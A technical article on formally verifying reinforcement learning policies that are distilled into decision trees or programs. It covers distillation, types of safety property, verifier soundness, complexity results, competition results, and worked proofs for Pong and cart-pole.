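# Formal verification of decision-tree and programmatic reinforcement learning policies

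## Policies, distillation and what a formal proof is

Formal verification of reinforcement learning policies means proving mathematically that a learned controller behaves as required in every situation a specification covers, including situations nobody has tried. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are hard to prove things about. One line of work, which took shape in 2018, copies a network's behaviour into a decision tree or a short program and proves properties of the copy instead. Its motivating applications are those where a rare mistake can have serious consequences, such as self-driving cars, walking robots and air traffic control.

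### Networks, trees and programs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The standard model, given in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), is a Markov decision process (S, A, T, R), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state and R gives the rewards. A policy, also called a controller, is a rule π that maps a state to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Because this objective is an average, a policy can score very well and still crash in rare runs.

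When the states are numerous or continuous, the policy is usually a neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, so layer i computes zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) mostly studies ReLU networks, in which σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer takes the state as input, and the last layer outputs either a score for each action or the action itself. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the network is hard to analyze because there are so many steps and nearly every weight affects nearly every decision.

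A decision tree chooses an action through a chain of tests. Each internal node compares one state variable with a constant (for example, whether the pole's angle is below 0.02), and the leaf at the end holds an action or, in some trees, a linear formula for one. Because each test uses only one variable, the states that reach a given leaf form a box, called the leaf region. If the leaf holds a plain action, the tree takes that action everywhere in the box.

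A programmatic policy is a short program written in a language that its designers restricted in advance. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) gives an example, found by search, that controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. Both branches use the same textbook control formula, which adds the current error, the sum of recent errors and the rate of change, weighted by 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 respectively. The program reads only two of the car's 29 sensors. More recent languages can be even smaller. *DiPRL* (2026) reports strong policies built from if-else statements alone, which makes them closely related to decision trees. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) points out that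 designers can choose a language whose programs are easier to understand and verify.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a simpler policy, the surrogate, to imitate the original network. The obvious method is to run the network, record what it does and fit a tree to the record. But a slightly wrong tree soon drifts into states that the network never visited, where the record offers no guidance. An algorithm called DAgger therefore runs the tree instead, has the network label every state that the tree visits with the action it would have taken, adds those labels to the data and fits a new tree, round after round. VIPER, the method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also gives each state a weight:

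w(s) = V\*(s) − minₐ Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and V\*(s) is the same total when the network also picks the first action. The weight is large where the worst action would lose a lot of reward and close to zero where the choice of action barely matters. VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights before fitting each tree, and keeps the best tree at the end.

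Both changes seem to help. Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 small policies and found that labelling the student's own states beat plain copying on classic control tasks and simulated robots. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score on the video game Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, where DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. However, Bastani and colleagues' bound on how much reward the copy loses assumes a kind of learner that does not exist for decision trees, and they describe the tree version as a heuristic.

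Nothing in this procedure makes the surrogate identical to the network. Researchers measure the resemblance, called fidelity, on samples. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) it is the share of 20,000 held-out states on which the tree and the network choose the same action, for trees of about 1,800 to 4,200 leaves. A fidelity of 99% would leave one sampled state in a hundred where the two disagree, and a proof about the tree is silent about what the network does there. (An alternative is to keep the network in charge and add a shield, a runtime check that overrides its unsafe actions.)

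### The closed loop, and a small example

A policy on its own answers one question at a time. What matters for safety is the closed loop, in which each action shapes the state that the policy sees next:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

The function f is the environment model. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, a recent method for verifying and repairing tree policies, take f to be deterministic, so that a start state fixes the whole run. The following system is of that kind, and small enough to check by hand:

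x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u

The state x is a single number, u is the action and x′ is the next state. With no action, the state moves 10% further from zero at every step, like a pole that has begun to topple. The controller is a tree with one test and two leaves. It outputs u = −1 if x is above 0, and u = +1 otherwise. Runs start anywhere in [−0.95, 0.95], and a state with |x| above 1 is unsafe. The run from x = 0.95 goes as follows.

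| Step | x | Action u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9500 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9450 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.9395 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.8703 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.6636 | −1 |
| 30 | 0.1275 | −1 |
| 31 | 0.0403 | −1 |
| 32 | −0.0557 | +1 |
| 33 | 0.0387 | −1 |

In the first step, growth adds 0.095 to the state x and the action subtracts 0.1, so x falls by 0.005. As x shrinks, the growth weakens and x falls faster. After step 31, x oscillates around zero. This is a single run from one starting state, so it proves nothing about other starting states.

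### Four kinds of property

**Local robustness** concerns a single decision. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if small errors in the state leave the action unchanged:

π(s) = π(s₀) for every s with ‖s − s₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm means that each variable may be off by up to ε. At x = 0.5 the small tree is robust for any ε below 0.5. The check needs no environment model, so Bastani and colleagues could run it on the real Pong game without having its dynamics. But we can learn little from it about what happens next. If we swap the two leaves of the small tree, so that it pushes the wrong way, every decision stays exactly as robust, yet a run from 0.95 lands on 1.145 after one step. Subtler failures are also possible. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate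 safety, because errors compound over a long run.

**Safety** is a claim about whole runs. With S₀ for the set of starting states and n for the horizon, the number of steps that the claim covers, it reads:

for all s₀ ∈ S₀ and all t ≤ n: sₜ ∉ Unsafe

Some proofs drop the limit n and cover all future time. For the small example, the claim is then that |xₜ| ≤ 1 for all t and every start in [−0.95, 0.95]. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which records a friendly competition between tools that verify neural controllers in closed loop, includes a more realistic case. A car follows another, the leader brakes suddenly, and for five seconds the gap must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The claim covers whole ranges of starting positions and speeds.

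A controller that keeps a car parked satisfies most safety properties, so specifications often demand progress as well. A **reach-avoid** property requires every run to get to a goal set without entering an unsafe one on the way:

for all s₀ ∈ S₀ there is a t ≤ n with sₜ ∈ Goal and sₖ ∉ Unsafe for all k ≤ t

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, has an "until" operator for this. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines "φ until ψ" to mean that φ stays true up to some moment when ψ becomes true, so the property is "not unsafe, until goal". If the goal for the small tree is |x| ≤ 0.1, the run in the table reaches it at step 31.

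**Stability** asks for more than arrival. It holds if there is a region of attraction R around the goal state, here taken as 0, from which every run converges:

for all s₀ ∈ R: sₜ → 0 as t → ∞

The small tree does not have this property. Its fixed-size push overshoots, so from any state within 0.04 of zero, the next state is more than 0.05 away, and no run can settle. High reward does not imply stability. Bastani and colleagues trained a network and a tree to balance a pole on a cart, and both earned the maximum reward without being stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up.

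### Proof, counterexample or no answer

A verifier takes a policy, a property and, for closed-loop claims, an environment model. Liu and colleagues list the possible results as "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A common method is to write the negation of the property as a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make the formula true. If no values do, the property holds; otherwise, the values that do are a counterexample. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of the function f(x) = x and the claim that its output is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1, which x = 0.99 refutes. The result is "unknown" when the tool can establish neither, for instance because it runs out of time or memory, or because its approximations are too coarse.

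A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. Many tools give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. In the small example, suppose a verifier lets x be anything in [−0.95, 0.95] and u, independently, anything in [−1, 1]. It concludes that the next state lies in [−1.145, 1.145], which overlaps the unsafe states, so it raises an alarm. This interval does contain every real next state, but reaching 1.145 requires u = +1 at x = 0.95, where the tree plays −1. Because the verifier ignores the link between state and action, it gives the same result for the good tree and the one with its leaves swapped. In König and colleagues' tool, likewise, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but they warn that an "unsafe"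 verdict may be inaccurate until someone finds a concrete run that fails.

A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong answers once it is implemented. In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the organisers award 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect results or missing counterexamples for three of the seven tools on the main track, 55 of them from one tool. Rounding caused some of the difficulty, because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. König and colleagues guard against rounding errors by moving every computed bound outwards, so that the computed set may be too large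 but not too small.

### Why a clean test record is not a proof

A continuous state space has infinitely many starting states, but testing can cover only finitely many. Falsification, the deliberate search for failures, is good at finding bugs, but finding no failures does not prove that there are none.

A decision tree with a high average reward can still have failures that testing is unlikely to find. König and colleagues used VIPER to extract decision trees for the cart and pole, selected those with near-maximal average reward, and checked whether the pole and the cart stayed within limits for 200 steps. For one tree, they found real violations from only 12 of 10⁸ sampled starts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about one chance in 8,300 of finding a failure, and a 95% chance of finding one would require about 25 million runs. Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem in a toy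 version of Pong, where a tree with a perfect test score could still miss the ball.

A statistical guarantee of 12 in 10⁸ would be good enough for many purposes, but König and colleagues reject such guarantees for safety-critical uses. The figure also holds only if each start comes up as often in use as it did in the test. If some quirk of the real cart keeps returning it to the bad corner of the starting box, the failure rate could be anything. A proof for every state in S₀ holds however often each start occurs, provided that f models the cart correctly.

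## How hard trees and neural networks are to check

How long a policy takes to verify depends on the kind of policy and on whether the property concerns one decision or a whole run. For one decision, the time to check a decision tree grows in proportion to the size of the tree, while every known method for neural networks can take exponential time. Trees lose most of this advantage when the property concerns a whole run.

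### One decision of a tree

Suppose that each state variable may lie anywhere in some range, so that the possible states form a box, here called the input box. We want to know which actions the tree can take there. The following procedure uses the leaf boxes of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, and gives an exact answer:

1. Start at the root, whose region is the whole state space.
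2. At a test such as x ≤ c, give each child a copy of the region. In the left child's copy, lower the upper limit of x to c. In the right child's copy, raise the lower limit of x to c.
3. At each leaf, compare the leaf region with the input box. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every variable.
4. Collect the actions of all the leaves that overlap.

If the collected actions are all the same, the tree is robust in the input box. This check takes O(nd) time for n nodes and d state variables. Chen and colleagues also give a version that takes O(n) time.

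One example is a three-leaf tree for balancing a pole on a cart, from *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023). Its inputs are the pole's angle θ, which is negative when the pole leans left, and the rate ω at which the angle changes. When the measured state is θ = 0.02 and ω = −0.10, the tree pushes right.

| Leaf region | Action | Distance from the measured state |
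|---|---|---|
| θ ≤ −0.014 | left | 0.034 |
| θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201 | left | 0.101 |
| θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201 | right | 0 |

If each measurement may be off by up to 0.03, then θ lies between −0.01 and 0.05, and ω between −0.13 and −0.07. These ranges form a box that overlaps only the third leaf region, so the tree pushes right whatever the true state is. If the error may be up to 0.05, θ can be as low as −0.03 and the box also overlaps the first region. The state θ = −0.02, ω = −0.10 is a counterexample.

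The last column lets us find which error sizes are safe without trying them one by one. It shows how far the variables must move to enter each region, counting only the variable that has to move furthest. The nearest leaf with a different action is 0.034 away, so the tree is robust at this state for every ε below 0.034 but not at 0.034.

Larger boxes are no harder to check, because the procedure visits each leaf at most once whatever the size of the box. For example, we could ask whether the tree always pushes left when θ is below −0.05, whatever ω is. The first leaf region contains all of those states, so the answer is yes.

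Some trees use tests that combine several variables, such as θ + 0.1ω ≤ 0. These cut the state space diagonally, so the leaf regions are no longer boxes, and comparing ranges one variable at a time no longer works. Bastani and colleagues instead solve one linear program per leaf. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. Here it looks for the smallest ε for which some state s satisfies

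- every test on the path to the leaf, and
- |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every variable i.

For a single diagonal test, we can find the answer by hand. At the measured state above, θ + 0.1ω equals 0.01. Lowering both variables by ε lowers the sum by 1.1ε, so the decision changes at ε = 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. The whole check requires solving one linear program per leaf, so the amount of computation is still modest.

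Programs made of nested if-else statements with linear conditions work the same way, because each path through the program acts as a leaf. But even a short program can have many paths. A sequence of k if-statements can have 2ᵏ paths, so a 30-line program may have a billion.

### Why a ReLU network is harder

A ReLU network is a program of that kind. Each neuron computes y = max(0, x), which is an if-statement with two cases. In the active case x ≥ 0 and y = x, and in the inactive case x ≤ 0 and y = 0. Both cases are linear, so a linear program can settle the question once we fix the case of every neuron, but we do not know in advance which cases apply.

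The two-neuron network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes the absolute value of x. We want to prove that its output is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so if we bound the neurons separately, we can only conclude that their sum is at most 2. We get a tighter bound by splitting on which neuron is active. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and the output is x. If x ≤ 0, the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases. With n neurons, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

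*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. We can quickly confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample, or prove that none exists, would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Converting the network exactly into a tree doesn't avoid this difficulty, since the tree may need exponentially many leaves.

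The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For the clause above, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

This is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all m clauses, so the total is m exactly when every clause is true. We also have to rule out in-between inputs such as a = 0.5. For this the network can compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1, and we require the result to be zero. Now the question "can the total be m?" has the same answer as the puzzle. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for the last step would let 0.5 through, but this one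 repairs the argument.)

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to check. Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases, but Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and after enough splits every remaining neuron can be in only one case. General-purpose solvers did much worse. Z3, for instance, solved none of eight simple queries within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

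Unlike a tree's, a neural network's verification time depends heavily on the size of the input box. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same for disturbances up to 0.01, but 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for disturbances up to 0.1. A wider box leaves more neurons undecided, so the verifier has to split more of them.

### Ensembles of trees

Machine-learning practitioners often add up the outputs of many trees, as in random forests and gradient-boosted trees, because the sum usually predicts better than any one tree. Such an ensemble can be harder to check than its individual trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that checking the robustness of an ensemble is NP-complete, as Chen and colleagues recount.

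The 3-SAT construction helps explain why sums of trees are hard to check. A small tree can test whether a clause is true by comparing a, b and c with 0.5, then outputting 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The sum of m such trees is m exactly when all m clauses are true. Each tree is trivial to check by itself, but checking the sum is hard because one input has to satisfy all the clauses at once.

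The verifier must pick one leaf from each tree, check that the leaves' regions, which are boxes, share a point, and add up the outputs. With K trees of n leaves there are up to nᴷ combinations. Chen and colleagues noticed that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point, so it is enough to test pairs. From this they derived a second bound of order (2Kn)ᵈ, where d is the number of variables. This is polynomial for a fixed small d, but even for a control problem with only four state variables, ten trees of 100 leaves give 1.6 × 10¹³.

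Chen and colleagues make large ensembles easier to check by computing a guaranteed lower bound on robustness instead of the exact value. On a 200-tree classifier of handwritten digits, this took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) defines a restricted class of "large-spread" ensembles, which a verifier can check in O(N + m log m) time for m trees and N nodes. Unrestricted ensembles have no guarantee of a fast exact check, so a designer who replaces a distilled tree with such a forest to gain some reward gives up the main reason for distilling.

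### The 2018 comparison, and network verifiers since

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to check a tree and a network that both play Pong. Computing the exact robustness of their 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. For the network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Checking the tree was therefore between 4 and more than 1,200 times faster.

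The comparison was not perfectly even, because the tree imitated a different network, one that played from images. Reluplex also located the nearest change of action only to within 0.1, while the tree method located it to within 0.00001. Checking the tree could also have been much faster. Each of its tests used one variable, so comparing boxes could have replaced solving linear programs. With 385 leaves and seven variables, that would have taken fewer than 3,000 comparisons of ranges, which a computer finishes in well under a second. For a larger tree of 7,967 nodes, the linear programs took 36 to 40 seconds per state. This was about 13 times as long for about ten times as many nodes, so the growth was close to linear.

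These timings are mainly of historical interest now, because network verifiers have improved enormously. The leading ones bound each undecided neuron's output between two straight lines, then carry these bounds through the network to get a guaranteed range for the final output. If that range isn't enough to prove or disprove the property, they split a neuron or cut the input box into parts and repeat the calculation on each part. Graphics processors compute the bounds very quickly.

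ACAS Xu shows the progress most clearly. Its 186 standard checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. A check counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had the following results on a selection of benchmarks.

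| What the tool checked | Parameters in the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder to check | 13,000 to 625,000 | 171 of 220 |
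| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. α,β-CROWN solved every check on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those checks let only a single pixel vary, but it failed on more than a third of the checks on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The transformer and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude the easy cases, so their percentages are not failure rates for typical networks.

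The rewritten networks are existing networks changed to have more undecided neurons while still computing the same function. This makes the same property harder to check, so the difficulty depends partly on how a function is written down. The competition also included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, much as in the worst-case hardness proof. Three tools solved all 100, while two others proved only 9 of the 50 formulas that have no solution.

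A "verified" result in such a competition is not always a proof. One entrant, NNV, relies partly on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It returned positive verdicts on 190 of 200 image checks, but α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's positive verdicts conflict with α,β-CROWN's results.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call checks of single decisions the most mature part of the field, but note that the trade-off between precision and scale is still severe for policies with many inputs. For a small control network, a verifier can now often settle a single decision in under two minutes, so a designer who only cares about such decisions may not need a tree. A tree still has the advantage that we can calculate beforehand how long the check will take, whereas with a network we usually have to run the check to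 find out.

### Whole runs

The complexity is different when the property concerns the closed loop. Schilling and colleagues proved that checking reach-avoid properties of systems controlled by a decision tree is PSPACE-complete if the horizon is bounded, and undecidable if it is not. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, even if it needs exponential time. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case.

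Complicated physics is not the cause. The results hold even when the environment does nothing but add the action to the state:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ

In the proof, the tree simulates a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Each memory cell has its own state variable, which stores the cell's content. Two more variables store the computer's internal state and the position of the cell it is reading. At each step, the tree tests these values and reaches a leaf, whose action is the difference between the old values and the new ones.

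In a small example from Schilling and colleagues, the memory has three cells holding 2, 1 and 3, where 2 and 3 mark the ends. The internal state is 0 and the position is 1, so the full state of the system is (2, 1, 3, 0, 1). In this situation, the program writes 0, goes to internal state 2 ("accept") and moves one cell to the right. The matching leaf therefore holds the action (0, −1, 0, 2, 1), and adding it to the state gives (2, 0, 3, 2, 2). The tree has 36 leaves, one for each combination of three internal states, three positions and four symbols. If the goal set contains all states in which the fourth variable is 2, the system reaches its goal exactly when the computer accepts its input.

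This construction starts from a single state, so a verifier could run the system to check it, but the run may be extremely long. With three internal states, four symbols and 20 cells of input, such a computer can go through about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ configurations before it has to repeat one. Writing that horizon down takes only 16 digits, so a short problem description can require a very long simulation. This difficulty does not arise for the horizons of real tasks, which are often a few hundred steps.

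Practical checks are hard for a different reason. They start from a whole set of states. Suppose this set contains every combination of values between 0 and 1 for the variables in the earlier 3-SAT clauses. At step i, the tree outputs 1 if clause i is true, and the environment adds the output to a score. After m steps, some run has a score of m exactly when the formula has a solution, so checking even m steps can be as hard as 3-SAT. The final score is a sum of m outputs of the tree, so over a run a single tree can behave like an ensemble and become hard to check for the same reason.

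Without a limit on the number of steps, three state variables are enough to make verification undecidable. Schilling and colleagues use two of them as counters that can grow without bound, and the third as the line number of a program. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, jumps to another line if the counter is zero, or stops. A tree can carry out all these instructions because it only has to test the line number and whether a counter is zero. Programs with two counters can perform any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. No verifier can therefore decide every case, but a proof for a particular system is still possible. Schilling and colleagues proved that the three-leaf tree above keeps its pole balanced forever.

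Neural networks are no easier to check. Schilling and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Hyötyniemi that systems controlled by a network can also perform any computation. In practice, Marzari and colleagues report that the computed sets of reachable states become less precise as the horizon grows, and that verifiers have to split the starting set into smaller and smaller parts.

### Does a small tree make the check easy?

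People often recommend trees for verification because they are small, and size does determine how much computation it takes to check a single decision. For a whole run, the number of leaves gives only an upper limit on the computation, usually a very loose one.

A verifier that follows sets of states must split any set that overlaps several leaf regions, because the tree may assign different actions to different parts of the set. With ℓ leaves, one set can become up to ℓ sets after one step and ℓᵏ after k steps. Schilling and colleagues verified a tree of 177 nodes that steers a simulated quadrotor for 30 steps. The check finished within minutes, even though the tree's 89 leaves allow up to 89³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁵⁸, sets, which is more than any computer could process.

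The one-variable system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with its two-leaf tree, shows how this is possible. Suppose that runs start anywhere in [0.90, 0.95]. The whole interval is above 0, so the tree outputs −1 for all of it, and the verifier has to follow only one set. After 24 steps that set is [0.015, 0.508], which is still above 0, so the verifier is following one set when the limit is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. At step 25 the set is [−0.083, 0.458], which contains 0, so the verifier has to split it.

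If the runs instead start anywhere in [−0.95, 0.95], the set crosses the boundary immediately. There are two sets after one step, four after two steps and eight after three. The tree and the environment are the same as before, and only the starting set has changed. (In this example the eight sets overlap and together form a single interval, so a verifier could merge them without losing anything. With more variables, merging usually adds states that the system cannot reach.)

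Schilling and colleagues came to the same view from their experiments, where the most important factor was how often the reachable states partly crossed a decision boundary. They point out that a run may never reach some leaves, and that a set doesn't need to be split between leaves that hold the same action. They did not test this by varying tree size and crossings separately, but one of their comparisons supports it. They gave the pole balancer, whose tree has only three leaves, to a general-purpose verifier for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The verifier handled the first four control periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck in the fifth, when it first had to split a set.

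Boundary crossings can make a tree harder to check than a network. A network that outputs a continuous action usually gives similar actions in similar states, so nearby states tend to stay together. A tree can switch from full force left to full force right across a boundary, which sends neighbouring states in different directions. But the tree's boundaries are explicit, so the verifier can split the set of states exactly along them.

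One remedy is to split the starting set into smaller parts, so that each part crosses a boundary as a whole or not at all. In the example, runs from [0.90, 0.95] first cross zero anywhere from step 25 to step 32. Those from [0.945, 0.95] all cross at step 31 or 32, so the verifier can follow a single set for longer. But the verifier must repeat the analysis for every part, and the number of parts grows quickly with the number of state variables.

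Before starting a long verification, it therefore makes sense to simulate a few hundred runs from neighbouring starting states and count how often the tree gives them different actions at the same step. Even a tree with hundreds of leaves may be manageable if this happens rarely, but a tree with three leaves may be too hard if it happens at almost every step.

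## Proving that a policy never fails in games and planning problems

Proving that a particular tree never fails may take only seconds. In an early example, Bastani and colleagues used a simplified version of Pong because they had no environment model for the real Atari game.

### A losing game as a formula

In the toy version, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom edge. The ball rebounds from the paddle, the sides and the top, where a wall replaces the opponent. Five variables describe the state: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vx, vy) and the position xp of the paddle's centre. At each step, the policy moves the paddle left or right or keeps it still. The paddle extends 4 units to either side of its centre, so the player misses the ball and loses when y = 0 and |x − xp| ≥ 4.

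For example, a ball at x = 15 and y = 12 with velocity (1, −2) reaches the bottom after six steps, at x = 21. By then the centre of the paddle must be between 17 and 25.

Bastani and colleagues trained a network of 600 neurons to play this game and distilled it into a tree of 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves. In tests, both the network and the tree kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps. They wanted to know whether the tree would keep the ball in play forever from every start in the upper half of the screen.

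A solver can only handle a formula with finitely many variables, so the claim about all future time has to follow from a claim about a limited number of steps. Bastani and colleagues assumed that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1. Bounces never change the speed, because the toy game has no friction. The ball therefore needs at most 20 steps to fall from top to bottom and at most 20 to rise again. This led them to the following claim:

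> If the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be in the upper half again within 40 steps.

A ball that gets past the paddle never comes back, so the player cannot lose before the ball returns. Once it has returned, the claim applies again, and so on without end. (The inductive invariant, the set that runs never leave, is the upper half together with all the states that the ball passes through on its way back.)

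To write this as a formula, Bastani and colleagues gave each step its own copy of the five variables. The states s₀ to s₄₀ contain 205 unknown numbers in total. The rules of the game and the tree then say how each state follows from the one before. Together they are piecewise linear, which means that the state space splits into regions S₁, …, Sₖ and that the next state is a linear function fᵢ of the current one within each region. One region might contain the states in which the tree moves the paddle right and the ball hits nothing. There, x grows by vx, y grows by vy, the paddle shifts by a fixed amount and the velocity stays the same. In a neighbouring region the ball hits a side wall, and vx changes sign. The condition for step t is

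φₜ: for every region Sᵢ, if sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ then sₜ = fᵢ(sₜ₋₁)

(Bastani and colleagues print this with "or" between the regions, which would allow almost any move. The argument needs "and".) With U for the upper half, the whole claim is

(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ s₀ ∈ U) ⇒ (s₁ ∈ U ∨ … ∨ s₄₀ ∈ U)

The solver Z3 receives the negation: all 40 steps obey the rules, the ball starts in U, and none of the later states is in U. Any 205 numbers that satisfy this describe a game that the tree loses. The conditions are linear equations and inequalities, combined with "and", "or" and "not", so Z3 can in principle always decide whether they can be satisfied.

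There are up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of leaves, but Z3 can rule out many at once. When it finds that a few conditions contradict each other, it discards every sequence that contains them. Bastani and colleagues also made the formula easier to solve by considering only balls that are moving down and checking only whether the ball ever moves up again. This is enough because a falling ball can only turn round by hitting the paddle, and nothing stops it on the way back up.

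### The counterexample and two repairs

Z3 found a game that the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues studied this game by hand and found two ways to repair the system:

- They added one test at the top of the tree, which makes it take a safer action in a region where its original action was clearly bad.
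- They left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, so that it reaches 4.5 units to either side.

Z3 then proved for each repaired version that the player never loses. Every check took just under five seconds. (Later researchers automated this kind of repair, and whether the original network shares the tree's flaw is a separate question.)

The proofs cover only the repaired systems, because the original tree with the original paddle does lose. The first repair produces a new policy, and the second puts the old policy into an easier game. An engineer still designing a machine may be able to make a change like lengthening the paddle, but someone who has to play a fixed game cannot. The proofs also depend on the ball's minimum speed. If the ball could fall at 0.1 units per step, the same argument would need a formula with 400 steps instead of 40.

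### Ten steps of balancing a pole

Bastani and colleagues proved much less about balancing a pole on a cart. Their policy was a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) that pushes the cart left or right. It had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole tip too far. The cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity could each start anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only after two simplifications.

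The proof covers only ten steps. In Pong, a finite check was enough to prove safety for all time because the ball returns to the upper half. Bastani and colleagues had no similar set of states to which the cart and pole must return, though they suggested looking for one. An ordinary test episode lasts 200 steps, so a tree could pass the check and still drop the pole in the remaining 190. The check does exclude the crudest policies, such as always pushing the cart in the same direction, which drops the pole after about nine steps in the standard version of the task. König and colleagues have since proved an average of at least 92.7 steps, for trees that they repaired in the process.

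Bastani and colleagues also replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, s′ = As + Ba, because the true ones contain sines and cosines. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright. For example, it replaces sin θ with θ, and even at 12 degrees, where the standard task counts the pole as fallen, these differ by less than 1%. But the errors can add up from step to step, and Z3's proof doesn't account for them, so it holds only for the approximate equations. To extend the proof to the true equations, Bastani and colleagues proposed, as future work, enclosing them between linear upper and lower bounds and showing that every motion within the bounds is safe.

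In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) repeated the proof for mixtures of trees, with the same ten steps and linear approximation. In a mixture, a gate chooses one of several small trees, and that tree chooses the action. The gate gives each tree a linear score and turns the scores into probabilities with exponentials, which Z3 handles badly. The tree with the highest score always has the highest probability, so Vasic and colleagues could leave out the exponentials without changing any decision.

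All of their mixtures passed the check. It took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight, so checking even ten steps becomes slow as the policy grows. But small mixtures were enough for this task. The best ones combined two trees that contain no tests, which amounts to a single rule that pushes right if a weighted sum of the four variables is above a threshold and left otherwise.

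### When a computer can list the states

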